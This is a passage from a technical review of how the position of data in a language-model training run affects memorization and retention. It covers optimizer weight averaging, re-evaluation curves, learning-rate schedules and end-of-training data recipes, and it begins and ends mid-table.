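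|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 54% |
| 4 | 50% | 56% |
| 16 | 55% | 73% |
| 64 | 73% | 99.6% |
| 256 | 99.9% | 100% |

A single copy of a passage barely changes the odds that a model memorizes it, and the position of that copy unsurprisingly has an even smaller effect. Dilution also reduces memorization. When the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, with the same number of copies, it memorized less on nearly every test. The copies were farther apart, and more of the training went to other text.

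Based on these results, *Hubble* recommends that developers place sensitive data early and dilute it in a larger body of text. Lesci and colleagues also suggest early placement for text that a model should learn from without memorizing. This advice holds only if the text does not appear again later in training. A developer who moves a leaked document to the first quarter of training but misses dozens of other copies in the web data will gain very little. Even without later copies, early placement reduces the risk of disclosure but does not remove every trace of the text, as Kuditipudi's results show.

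### Why exact recall looks even

These findings do not explain why Biderman and colleagues saw such an even spread of memorized sequences in models that favour recent text. One reason is that exact recall has a threshold. To reproduce 32 tokens, the model must rank the correct token first 32 times in a row. The average effect of a single copy in Banaei's experiment, 0.023 per token, makes each token only about 2% more probable, which changes the model's first choice only where two candidates were already almost tied. Most sequences are far above or below the threshold, so a slightly later position will not move them across it.

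*Hubble* directly shows the same gap between measures. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia passages had a detectably lower loss after 4 copies, but the model did not reproduce them noticeably better until after 16.

The other reason is that most of the text models can reproduce exactly occurs many times in their training data. If a software licence appears 300 times, shuffling scatters the copies evenly through the run. Biderman's test counts a memorized sequence at each of those 300 positions, including the early ones, even though the model may remember the licence only because it saw another copy near the end. The test should therefore find such text spread evenly, however strong the recency effect is. Deduplication can miss near-identical boilerplate like that in Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment.

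In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied how well a model retains repeated and rare texts as training continues. They sampled sequences that Pythia had memorized, some occurring more than five times in the training data ("recited") and others five times or fewer ("recollected"), along with matching groups that it had not memorized. At a series of checkpoints, they simulated one training step on a batch that included these sequences and calculated how much each part of the update improved or worsened the model's prediction of each sequence.

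The main measure was alignment, the cosine of the angle between the direction in which an update moves the weights and the direction that would most reduce the loss on a sequence. A value of 1 means the update reduces the loss as much as a step of its size can, 0 means it makes no difference, and a negative value means it increases the loss. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the update from training on a recited sequence had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 with that same sequence. The figure was about 0.25 for recollected sequences and 0.18 for sequences the model had not memorized.

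The rest of the training data increasingly worked against the recited sequences, but on average had almost no effect on the recollected ones. This suggests that training keeps overwriting a model's memory of repeated text and new copies restore it, while the model retains certain rare texts because later updates happen to have little effect on them. In both cases, the position of a particular copy would make little difference to exact recall, which fits Biderman's result. The evidence is only suggestive, since Eichin and colleagues studied just 32 sequences of each kind per model and used simulated updates.

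They also found that exact recall is a fragile measure. When they retested sequences from a published list of text that Pythia models had memorized, the models failed to reproduce 10–20% of them, usually because of a few wrong tokens. The likely cause is small numerical differences between computers. If such differences can change the result for that many sequences, a weak effect of training order would be easy to miss.

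### Early exposure can matter more after fine-tuning

The experiments so far measured how well a model predicts or reproduces its training text. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, also tested whether a model can use what it remembers, and got a different ranking of early and late data. They pretrained BERT, an older type of language model that learns by filling in hidden words, on 60 million tokens of Wikipedia mixed with 100 copies of a set of film reviews. Each review was labeled for how positive it was, and some later served as test questions.

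They measured memorization and exploitation. Memorization was how much better the pretrained model filled in labels for test reviews it had seen than for reviews it had not. Exploitation was how much more accurate the model was on the seen reviews than on the unseen ones after it was fine-tuned to classify reviews.

Exploitation was highest, at 17 percentage points, when the reviews appeared in the first third of pretraining, and it fell as they appeared later. Reviews in the last third produced no exploitation, though memorization of them remained fairly high. Memorization was highest for reviews in the middle. Testing recall at the end of pretraining would therefore not have identified the placement that gave the largest advantage after fine-tuning.

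The falling learning rate explains part of this. When Magar and Schwartz repeated the experiment at a constant rate, both memorization and exploitation of the late reviews increased. They suggest that early exposure can also leave an implicit memory that the model can use after fine-tuning but that does not show up when it fills in labels. The experiment shows that a model can memorize some data more without exploiting it more. However, it is very small by current standards, and exploitation varied with the fine-tuning seed, so the size of the effect may not carry over to modern models.

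Late data can change how a model behaves at the end of pretraining. Biderman and colleagues reran the last 7% of training for Pythia models from saved checkpoints, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. On a test of how the models associate pronouns with occupations, all the retrained models gave fewer stereotyped answers, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotypes to favouring their opposite. They did not try the same change early in training or fine-tune the models afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether late data has more effect than early data, or whether the effect would last.

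### Models also encode how recently they learned something

How recently a model saw data can affect its internals in ways that recall and likelihood don't fully measure. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on six sets of questions and answers, one after another. The questions were about 16,000 famous people, whose names they replaced with random strings so that the model could not use information about them from earlier training. Each person appeared in only one set.

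They then gave the model new questions about these people and recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. When they averaged the activations for each set and projected the six averages onto a plane, the points lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training. A simple classifier using only the activations could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with about 90% accuracy, including people who were not in the classifier's training data. Differences in the model's loss or confidence did not fully explain this.

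When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on one of the earlier sets again, that set moved to the most recent end of the line. A set's position therefore seems to reflect its latest exposure more than its first. Recency doesn't fully explain the position, though, because training on a set for longer also moved it further towards the recent end. The original order was still detectable after 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, when the classifier could tell the first set from the last about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

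It is not clear whether models use information about when they learned something by default. They can at least access it, since after extra fine-tuning on the task, the model could identify which training stage a person came from with about 80% accuracy, even for people who were not in that extra training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that this information could affect how models handle conflicting information, which would matter to anyone who uses late training to replace something a model learned earlier. But their experiments involved fine-tuning in separate stages, and nobody has yet shown that a model retains similar information about the order of data in a shuffled pretraining run.

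## How the optimizer weights data by its position

With AdamW, the optimizer used in most large training runs, each update contributes a share of the final weights. The learning-rate schedule, weight decay and number of steps determine these shares, so developers can calculate them before training starts. Bergsma and colleagues built on this calculation to predict which part of a run the finished model would retain best, then trained models to test whether selected data had the most effect when placed there. The best position was generally late in training, but before the last steps if the learning rate fell to zero.

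### The finished weights as an average

At step i, AdamW computes the new value of each weight as

wᵢ = (1 − ηᵢλ) wᵢ₋₁ − ηᵢuᵢ

Here wᵢ₋₁ is the weight before the step, ηᵢ is the learning rate at that step, λ is the weight-decay setting, and uᵢ is the direction the optimizer computes from the gradients. It computes uᵢ by dividing a running average of recent gradients by a running measure of their size, so uᵢ usually lies between about −1 and 1 however large the gradients are.

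Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, pointed out that this rule is a moving average in disguise. Write αᵢ for ηᵢλ and xᵢ for −uᵢ/λ. The last term, −ηᵢuᵢ, then equals αᵢxᵢ, and the rule becomes

wᵢ = (1 − αᵢ) wᵢ₋₁ + αᵢxᵢ

Each step keeps most of the old weight and adds a small fraction of xᵢ. With λ at 0.1, a common setting for language models, xᵢ lies between about −10 and 10, so each step moves the weight a tiny fraction of the way toward a distant target. The targets from different batches mostly cancel out, and the final weight reflects what they have in common.

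Suppose training takes three steps and αᵢ is 0.1 at each one, which is thousands of times larger than in a real run. In the final weight, x₃ has a coefficient of 0.1. The coefficient of x₂ is 0.09, because the third step shrank it by a tenth, and that of x₁ is 0.081, because the second and third steps each shrank it by a tenth. The starting weight w₀ has a coefficient of 0.729. The four coefficients add up to 1 because the final weight is a weighted average.

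In a run of T steps, the coefficient of update i is

cᵢ = ηᵢλ × ∏(j>i) (1 − ηⱼλ)

The symbol ∏ denotes the product of the factors for every step j after i, up to step T. The first part, ηᵢλ, is how strongly the update entered the average, and the product is the fraction left after later weight decay. A higher learning rate at step i therefore raises that step's coefficient, while higher rates at later steps lower it. Wang and Aitchison derived the coefficients for a constant learning rate, and *Straight to Zero*, an earlier paper by Bergsma and colleagues, extended the result to any schedule.

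The coefficients are shares in a sum and do not measure the effect of removing a batch. Each update depends on the weights that earlier updates produced, so removing one batch would change every update after it. *Straight to Zero* acknowledges this and uses the average as a conceptual model, to be judged by whether it predicts experimental results.

### The AdamW timescale

Under a constant learning rate, the average reaches back over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. Dividing by the length of the run gives the AdamW timescale:

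τ = 1/(ηλT)

When the schedule changes the learning rate, η is the peak rate. A τ of 0.1 means the optimizer would average over about the last tenth of the run if the rate stayed at its peak. For the K2-Horizon flagship, τ is about 0.22.

The number of steps is the number of training tokens, D, divided by the batch size in tokens, B, so τ also equals B/(ηλD). A developer can therefore change the timescale unintentionally. Doubling the length of a run with the other settings fixed halves τ, so the finished weights depend on a smaller fraction of the data.

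Wang and Aitchison found that the best timescale, measured in passes through the data, stayed roughly the same as the dataset grew, both for image classifiers and for a 124-million-parameter language model. They recommended reducing weight decay as the dataset grows. Bergsma and colleagues later found that, in language-model pretraining, the best timescale, τ, becomes shorter as the number of training tokens per parameter rises, so the longer a given model trains, the larger the proportion of its early updates the optimizer should discard.

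### A worked example

Consider a run with τ = 1/3, ignoring warmup, and let t be the position in the run, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. If the learning rate is constant, every update enters with equal strength and only the later shrinkage differs. Multiplying thousands of factors slightly below 1 gives an exponential, so the coefficient is proportional to

c(t) ∝ e^(−(1 − t)/τ)

The first update has e^(−3), or about 5%, of the last update's weight. The final third of the run accounts for 63% of the average and the first third for 9%.

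With linear decay to zero, a later update enters with less strength but also undergoes less shrinkage. At position t, the learning rate is (1 − t) times its peak. The shrinkage still to come depends on the area under the rest of the schedule, which is a triangle of area (1 − t)²/2. Together these give

c(t) ∝ (1 − t) × e^(−(1 − t)²/(2τ))

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the coefficient peaks at position t = 1 − √τ. With τ = 1/3, the peak is about 42% of the way through the run. The final third now accounts for only 15% of the average.

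*Straight to Zero* argues that linear learning rate decay works well partly because it averages the updates more evenly, which cancels more of the gradient noise. Sudden drops in the learning rate leave the late updates with too little weight to help, which may be why schedules with such drops do worse.

### Why early updates lose their value

Bergsma and colleagues found that early coefficients affect retention much less than their size implies. If retention depended only on the coefficients, the finished model in this example would best retain text from 42% of the way through training. In one experiment, the researchers raised and lowered the learning rate in cycles, which produced a series of peaks in the coefficients. The finished model's loss was clearly lower on batches at the late peaks but hardly lower on batches at the early ones.

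Whether an update helps a batch depends on the rest of the network. For example, consider a toy network whose output is the product of two weights, a and b. If a higher output would reduce the loss on an early batch when b is 0.5, the optimizer might raise a by 0.1, which raises the output by 0.05. If later data push b to −0.5, the same increase in a lowers the output by 0.05. The update may still be fully present in a, but it now makes the prediction for the early batch worse.

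Bergsma and colleagues treat the loss on a batch as a parabola in each weight. The parabola's lowest point moves as the other weights change, which they call minimizer drift. An update pulls the weight towards the lowest point at that time, so a large coefficient on the update is useful only if the point has not moved far by the end of training. In their analysis, the speed of the drift depends on the learning rate and the curvature of the loss. They measure drift in fractions of a run instead of steps because earlier research suggests that curvature follows a similar course in small and large models at the same fraction of training.

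This kind of forgetting happens even without weight decay. When Bergsma and colleagues turned weight decay off, so that old updates did not shrink at all, the retention curve was almost the same as under very weak weight decay. The speed of forgetting in other experiments also suggests that drift matters more than weight decay. The documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted lost most of their effect within 16,000 updates, much faster than weight decay alone would shrink an update in the K2-Horizon run, though the models differ.

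### Predicting the curve

Low points on the training re-evaluation curve (TREC) mark the parts of the run that the finished model retained best. To predict the curve's shape, Bergsma and colleagues combined the coefficient with a term for drift:

predicted loss = 1 − c(t)^0.5 × t^m

Loss here is on a relative scale, where 1 means the model does no better on the batch than if it had forgotten that batch. t^m is close to 0 early in training and reaches 1 at the end, so it discounts early updates. A larger m discounts more of the run. The quadratic analysis motivates a correction for drift but does not yield this exact formula. The power law was chosen because it fitted, and the exponent on c(t) was fixed at 0.5 because changing it made little difference.

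With an illustrative m of 2, the best position in the worked example moves from 42% to about 82%. The table shows the result at several positions. Each column is scaled so that the highest value in its schedule is 100. The last column shows the size of the predicted drop in loss.

| Position in run | Coefficient, constant rate | Coefficient, linear to zero | Predicted retention, linear to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
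| Start | 5 | 64 | 0 |
| 25% | 11 | 92 | 13 |
| 50% | 22 | 98 | 53 |
| 75% | 47 | 65 | 96 |
| 90% | 74 | 28 | 91 |
| 95% | 86 | 14 | 72 |
| End | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Placing data anywhere from 75% to 90% of the way through training is predicted to work nearly as well as placing it at the best position, but the last few percent are predicted to be much worse. The best position depends heavily on m. It would be 72% of the way through if m were 1, and 91% if m were 5.

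Under the same formula, the best-retained position changes with the learning rate schedule. With a constant rate, both terms rise until the end, so the last batch is retained best. In a warmup-stable-decay run with the same timescale and a linear decay over the last tenth of training, data at the start of the decay is retained best.

Bergsma and colleagues used small runs to fit m as a function of the timescale τ and the number of training tokens per parameter, so that they could choose m without first training the full model. Runs needed a larger m when the timescale was shorter and, to a lesser extent, when there were more tokens per parameter.

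### How well the prediction fits

The study covers about 600 of these curves, for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The runs used 20 to 1,280 training tokens per parameter, so some were near the most compute-efficient length and others were many times longer.

The timescale τ largely determined where the valley lay, and a longer timescale moved it earlier, as the formula for the coefficients implies. When Bergsma and colleagues varied the batch size, the learning rate or the weight decay, runs with the same τ had curves of nearly the same shape. The curve for a model with 3.3 billion parameters matched the curve for one with 111 million, although the larger model used about 1,000 times as much computation. Large changes to the settings that control Adam's running averages of gradients had little effect on the shape.

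The number of tokens per parameter mainly affected the depth of the valley. Models trained on more data for their size had shallower valleys, so a batch's position made less difference to the final loss on that batch. This suggests that careful placement helps most in runs near the compute-efficient length, and less in small models trained for very long.

To test the formula, they fitted m using only 111-million-parameter models and then predicted the curves for larger ones. The correlation between the predicted and actual curves was 0.984 at 610 million parameters and 0.986 at 3.3 billion, where 1 would mean an identical shape. These figures slightly overstate the formula's success, because using a single value of m for every run already gave a correlation of 0.84 at 610 million parameters. Correlation also does not measure the depth of the valley, which the formula does not predict.

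A fit on linear schedules worked less well for cosine schedules, with a correlation of 0.94. Refitting m on cosine runs raised the correlation to 0.98. A developer with an unusual schedule could train a small model with the same schedule, τ and tokens per parameter, and measure its curve rather than use the formula.

The clearest evidence for the drift term comes from two 3.9-billion-parameter models. They had the same learning-rate schedule, weight decay, batch size and data, so their coefficients were identical. One model started from random weights, and its valley came close to the end of the run. The other started from a model already trained on about 900 billion tokens, and its valley came near the middle, where the coefficients were highest. A network that has already done most of its learning changes less during the run, so its earlier updates remain useful.

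### Placing code-rich data in each tenth of a run

A low loss on old batches could just reflect memorization, which is of little use to a developer who wants better performance on new text. Bergsma and colleagues therefore tested whether the curve also predicts the best place for useful data. They trained 610-million-parameter models on 45 billion tokens from a general mix with no GitHub code and 5 billion from a mix that was 30% GitHub code. For each of three schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code-rich data in a different tenth of the run, and compared their losses on held-out text from the code-rich mix.

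In all three schedules, the best placement was the tenth of training with the lowest average loss on the re-evaluation curve. The most informative schedule kept the learning rate at its peak until 70% of the way through training, then cut it to 1% of the peak. The code-rich data had the most effect just before the cut, although the ordinary training loss fell quickly after it. A developer who used that fall in loss to choose the placement would have put the data too late.

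τ is about 0.1 in these runs, so the tenth of the run just before the cut accounts for about 60% of the average, while the last 30% accounts for about 3%. The loss still falls after the cut because smaller steps reduce noise, even if the model learns little from those later batches.

Under linear decay to zero, the last tenth of the run was the best place for the data. This agrees with the common practice of putting selected data at the end, although the curve turned upwards before the final step. Tenths of a run are too coarse to test that upturn. On this evidence, a developer whose selected data makes up much less than 10% of the run could do better by placing it slightly before the end.

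All thirty models did better on code than a model trained only on general text, but only the best placement in each schedule beat mixing the code-rich data evenly through the run. Concentrating the data in the wrong tenth of the run is therefore worse than spreading it evenly. The placement that helped code most also did the most damage to performance on general text, because it displaced general text from the most valuable part of the run.

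The agreement across three schedules is good evidence that the curve ranks positions usefully within a run. It is weaker evidence about small differences between neighbouring tenths, because each placement had only one training run. The experiment also used only one model size and one kind of selected data.

### Placing data during continual pretraining

When a developer trains a finished base model further, the same reasoning suggests an earlier peak within the new phase. The model has already completed nearly all of its training, so drift during the phase is small and t^m stays close to 1. The shape then depends almost entirely on the coefficients, which can peak well before the end if the learning rate falls to zero.

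Bergsma and colleagues tested this on their 3.9-billion-parameter model, whose learning rate had already reached zero after 900 billion tokens. They raised the rate again and trained for another 18 billion tokens, including a block of 1.3 billion from a mix rich in mathematics. They placed the block either at the very end or from about 60% to 67% of the way through, and compared the two placements at peak learning rates of 1%, 3% and 10% of the original peak.

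Mid-phase placement gave a lower loss on held-out mathematical text than end placement at all three rates. The effects were small, as expected for a block that made up only 0.14% of the model's total training. End placement was also easy to beat because, ignoring warmup, the average learning rate during the last 234 steps was about a tenth of the rate during the mid-phase block. The experiment therefore shows that the end can be a poor position, but not that the chosen position was the best.

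A good position did not make up for a bad learning rate. At the highest of the three learning rates, even the model with mid-phase placement did worse on mathematics than the original base model. In another run, Bergsma and colleagues put the mathematical data at the predicted low point of the original pretraining, about 97% of the way through. This matched the best result from continual pretraining, and it needed no extra training or tuning of a second learning rate.

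### Llama 3 and other published recipes

The same calculation may explain why annealing on the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks produced strong gains for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but not for the 405-billion-parameter one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the developers lowered the learning rate linearly to zero over the final 40 million tokens while increasing the share of very high-quality data.

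Bergsma and colleagues note that the 405-billion-parameter model had batches of 16 million tokens, so the 40-million-token phase lasted about three steps. They also note that the learning rate had already fallen to 0.0000008 when the phase began. If weight decay was 0.1, a common value, those steps together would account for roughly one ten-millionth of the final average. The model could have learned almost nothing from such data, whatever their quality.

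This is a convincing reason to expect no gain from that schedule, but it does not prove that the schedule caused the result. The 40-million-token phase belongs to the main production run, so the explanation holds only if the benchmark experiment used the same schedule. A larger model may also have had less to gain from simple mathematics problems. Repeating the experiment with a longer phase and a higher learning rate would distinguish between these explanations, but Bergsma and colleagues did not retrain any of the published models they analysed.

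The other comparisons with published recipes were also made after the fact. In one earlier study, a high-quality mix worked best when it filled the final 40% of training, and the predicted valley covers about the same span. OLMo 2 13B used its selected data only in the final 5.7% of training, and its predicted valley is much narrower. For Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model, the two late phases with selected data fall within the valley. The predicted loss is already rising during the first of these phases, so a slightly earlier start might have been better. The agreement is encouraging, although broad valleys are easy to match.

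Continued training can improve a model without better data, mainly because the learning rate falls. The original training run for Nemotron-4, a 15-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, lowered the learning rate only to 10% of its peak. When the developers continued training on the same kind of data and let the rate fall to zero, average accuracy rose from 48.9% to 51.5%.

### How far the results extend

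Cerebras Systems, a maker of AI chips, ran all of the TREC experiments, and no outside group appears to have replicated the placement sweep. Other groups have reported results that fit parts of it. *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024) tracked the loss on individual batches and found that models retained later batches better by the end of training, and retained nothing lasting from batches seen before the learning rate began to fall. *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026) found that high-scoring data improved a model when placed at the end of pretraining but made almost no difference when placed only at the start.

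The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) provides the closest outside test of the schedule's role. Its developers raised the share of curated data in the last 10% of training under two learning-rate schedules. With WSD, where that period coincided with the decay, the change improved the average benchmark score and produced the best of the four runs. With a cosine schedule, it slightly lowered the score. The cosine rate was by then only about 12% of its peak, which the developers suspect was too low for the model to adapt to the new mix. These results are what the coefficients would suggest, but four runs are too few to establish the schedule's role.

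Comparisons between optimizer settings are much less reliable than comparisons between positions in one run. In the placement sweep, two schedules could produce the same loss on old batches but noticeably different losses on new code. In the continual-pretraining test, the highest learning rate produced the deepest valley and the worst performance on held-out mathematics. Bergsma and colleagues speculate that a high rate made the model memorize particular texts instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. Whatever the cause, a developer cannot choose a learning-rate schedule by the lowest point on a predicted curve alone.

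All these tests measured loss at the end of training. They did not measure exact recall or whether the advantage of a good position survived post-training. The tests covered code, mathematics and general text. A document meant to shape a model's conduct goes through the same optimizer, so the same formula gives its coefficient, but its position could affect conduct in ways that loss does not capture.

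In principle, a developer could remove the valley and retain all data equally by choosing a schedule whose coefficients exactly offset the drift. The learning rate would have to start very high and fall very quickly, and schedules that fall so fast train worse models. Early updates come from a network that has learned little, and some of what they contribute is better discarded.

### Muon and other optimizers

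Many developers now use Muon instead of AdamW for a network's large internal matrices. Unlike AdamW, Muon transforms a whole matrix of averaged gradients at once so that a few directions don't dominate the update. But its weight decay usually takes the same form. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) gives the rule, which multiplies the old weights by the same factor, 1 − ηλ, before applying the new update.

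*Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (Everett and Qiu, 2026) shows that the averaging argument holds for any optimizer that applies weight decay separately from the update. The same formula for cᵢ therefore applies to Muon, although xᵢ is different. A model that uses Muon for some weights and AdamW for others can have two timescales, since the two optimizers may have different learning rates and weight decay.

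The drift term may not transfer as easily to Muon, and no published study appears to have plotted re-evaluation curves for that optimizer. There are some signs that Muon retains data differently from AdamW. In a fine-tuning experiment in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), Muon began memorizing random text earlier than AdamW and memorized more of it. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) found that after fine-tuning, models pretrained with Muon did better than AdamW models when pretraining was short and worse when it was long. Both results are reasons to measure m again for Muon before relying on it, although neither concerns position within pretraining.

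Some newer methods change how much weight old updates keep. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) proposes a version of Muon in which the shrinkage depends on the square of the learning rate, so the shrinkage fades faster as the rate falls. In the worked example, this would move the peak of the coefficients from 42% to about 31% of the way through the run. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) found that most of the method's reported gain disappears when ordinary Muon is tuned equally carefully, though the small remaining advantage grows with model size.

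Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, instead make weight decay inversely proportional to the number of steps completed. With fixed weight decay and a constant learning rate, the contribution of an update from halfway through a run shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer. Under their schedule, it settles at a fixed fraction of its original size. This change alone improved some optimizers by about 10% in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. Everett and Qiu found that the optimizers that benefit gain more with longer training. If developers adopt such schedules, they will have to recalculate where in a run to put their best data.

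## Gains from high-quality data at the end of a run

Midtraining on selected data can produce large gains. Walsh and colleagues report that it raised the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from 24.1% to 67.5%. But the selected data came last, arrived while the learning rate was falling, contained far more mathematics than the earlier data, and included problems much like those in the test. Any of these could have raised the score, and a developer deciding where to put another kind of text needs to know which of them did.

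### Why loss falls with the learning rate

Loss drops quickly when the learning rate falls, even if the data stay the same. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) introduced the WSD schedule in *MiniCPM*. The schedule makes this drop easy to see, but they left its cause for later analysis.

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation in which the loss is the height of a landscape and each setting of the model's weights is a location. The landscape is a long valley with steep walls and a river that runs gently downhill along the floor. Large steps carry the model far downstream, but the noise in each batch also bounces it between the walls, which keeps it above the river. When the steps shrink, the model bounces less and settles towards the floor, so the loss falls to reflect the progress it had already made downstream.

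For a simplified case, they proved that the expected loss is approximately

loss ≈ river(S) + (d − 1) × ησ² / 2

S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, and river(S) is the height of the river after travelling that far. The second term is the extra height from bouncing, where d is the number of weights, η is the current learning rate and σ² is the variance of the noise. If bouncing adds 0.10 to the loss at the peak learning rate, it adds 0.05 at half the peak.

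The formula shows why it can help to keep the learning rate high and lower it late. With the same peak rate, a WSD run that decays over its last tenth travels 95% as far as a constant-rate run and finishes near the river. A run with linear decay from start to finish also ends near the river, but travels only half as far as the constant-rate run.

The proof assumes plain gradient descent and a straight river, and it is a conjecture that real pretraining resembles this. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model at a constant learning rate and saved its weights after 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. They then measured the loss of blends of the two checkpoints in different proportions. Blends near the middle had lower loss than either checkpoint, as they would if the checkpoints were on opposite walls of a valley. In a second run, they lowered the learning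 rate after 20 billion tokens, and the loss of the blends fell smoothly from the earlier checkpoint to the later one. Both results fit the valley picture, but they cover only two lines through a 124-million-dimensional space.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the valley arises because some tokens are more predictable than others. They tested this on an invented language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. The steepness of the loss for a city equals 1 − Σ p², where p is the share of residents with each name. It is 0 if everyone has the same name and 0.9 if ten names are equally common. The model mainly learned the predictable names during the stable phase, and its predictions for cities with many names improved during the decay phase. In real text, a fact often has one correct continuation, while a phrase such as "I am" has many.

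The valley account explains why loss falls at the end of a run even without better data, but it doesn't explain why better data should go there. If models learn predictable facts mostly on the plateau, the account gives some reason to put factual text on the plateau instead. Bergsma and colleagues' test with a sudden cut in the learning rate showed that a fast-falling loss is a poor guide to where to place data.

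Tests of the peak learning rate for OLMo 2 partly support the valley account. Walsh and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model at four peak rates, from 0.0003 to 0.0012, for 300 billion tokens, then lowered each rate to zero over 50 billion more. The versions with higher rates had a higher loss before the decay, but all four ended with almost the same loss, and their average benchmark scores were between 62.5 and 64.1. As the account predicts, the decay removed nearly all of the extra loss from larger steps. But the account also predicts that larger steps carry a model further downstream, and a fourfold increase in the rate made little difference to the final loss or benchmark scores.

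### From a schedule to a data recipe

In 2024, several groups changed the training data while the learning rate was falling. In *Does Your Data Spark Joy?*, Blakeney and colleagues reported gains from raising the share of domain-specific text at the end of training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes an experiment in which Meta's developers annealed their 8-billion-parameter model on data that included the training sets of two math benchmarks, GSM8K and the harder MATH. The model's performance on the GSM8K and MATH validation sets improved by 24.0% and 6.4%, respectively, but the 405-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing. The annealing data for the released Llama 3 models excluded the training sets of common benchmarks.

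Meta also used annealing to compare datasets without a full pretraining run for each one. The developers took an 8-billion-parameter model halfway through training and lowered its learning rate to zero over 40 billion tokens, with 30% of the tokens from the dataset being tested and 70% from the usual mix.

Walsh and colleagues documented the data and procedure for OLMo 2's final training phase, called midtraining. For the 7-billion-parameter model, about 47% of the midtraining mix was filtered web text, 21% was mathematics and 17% was instruction data. The rest came from academic papers, encyclopedias and question-and-answer sites. Dedicated mathematical sources had made up about 0.6% of the pretraining data. The team ran midtraining three times on 50 billion tokens, in a different order each time, and averaged the resulting weights.

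If each run ends at a slightly different point around the valley floor, averaging the runs should bring the model closer to the river. For five of the six data mixes tested, the averaged model matched or beat the best single run on every measure. For the sixth, averaging improved the general scores but cut the score on a sample of GSM8K questions from 60.5% to 43%.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes an open recipe with a much longer final phase. Soofi S, a 30-billion-parameter model from a German consortium, trained on 20 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then on about 6.6 trillion tokens of selected data. The table gives the share of each kind of data in the two phases.

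| Data | Constant phase, % | Annealing phase, % |
|---|---|---|
| English web | 50.3 | 36.4 |
| Code | 14.6 | 16.4 |
| Reasoning | 10.4 | 11.8 |
| Academic and encyclopedic | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| German | 7.2 | 15.3 |
| Mathematics | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Instruction examples | 3.5 | 8.5 |

The change is smaller than in OLMo 2, partly because the main phase already contained a lot of code, mathematics and reasoning. The biggest increases are in German text and instruction examples. The developers also dropped the lower-quality web text and substituted new sources for some that the model had already trained on several times.

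The learning rate fell to 1% of its peak over the first 5 trillion tokens of this phase and stayed there for the remaining 1.6 trillion. Those last 1.6 trillion tokens account for about 1% of the summed learning rate in the phase, by a rough calculation from the schedule. The developers tried lowering the rate to zero over another 0.3 trillion tokens but discarded the result because it brought no clear benefit, which is unsurprising given how low the rate already was.

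Loss fell sharply when the annealing phase began, but here too the new data and the smaller steps began at the same time. By contrast, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, trained their Loopie models on 1.26 trillion tokens of selected data at the end but kept the learning rate at its peak, so that small steps would not weaken the influence of the best data. Their choice shows that some developers take the problem seriously, but they did not report a matching run with decay, so we can't tell whether a constant rate works better.

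### How far a small stock of useful data can go

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, ran controlled experiments on how a developer can best use a small amount of relevant text. They trained 150-million-parameter models for about 4 billion tokens, almost all from general web text. The relevant text, or target data, was 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction examples, which they could repeat. They measured loss on held-out text of the same kind as the target data.

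Because a small difference in loss is hard to interpret, they converted it into an amount of data. They trained reference models with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 million target tokens, mixed evenly through a run with a cosine schedule. They then fitted a curve to the results:

L(D) = aDᵇ + c

L is the loss, D is the number of distinct target tokens, and a, b and c are fitted constants. For any other model, the curve gives the amount of target data that the reference method would have needed to reach the same loss. The data efficiency of one method relative to another is the ratio of these amounts. Suppose two methods each use 4 million target tokens, but one matches a reference model trained on 5 million and the other matches a reference model trained on 15 million. The second method is three times as data-efficient as the first.

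The learning-rate schedule made the largest difference. With the target data at the end of the run under both schedules, decaying the rate over the last 10% of training was 28.47 times as data-efficient for mathematics as decaying it over the whole run. The target data, repeated 32 times, filled about the last 3% of the run. Over that stretch, the learning rate averaged about 1.6% of its peak under the long decay and about 16% under the short decay, so the short decay made the steps on mathematics data about ten times as large. This probably explains much of the gain, so the result is evidence against using very small steps on late data. Some decay still helped, and the best length was between 5% and 10% of the run.

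The direction of the effect is more certain than the exact figure of 28. The reference models covered only a 16-fold range of target data, so a 28-fold ratio must depend partly on extending the curve beyond the measured points.

Kotha and Liang also compared a single run that ends in a short decay with standard fine-tuning. In standard fine-tuning, the developer finishes pretraining on one cosine schedule, resets the optimizer's running averages, and starts a second cosine schedule on the target data. The table shows how much the single run improved on standard fine-tuning, and the further gains from two changes to the data order. The last two columns show gains over the single run with all its target data at the end and nothing else mixed in.

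| Target data | Single run vs fine-tuning | With replay | With replay and some target data earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 9.92× | 1.53× | 1.53× |
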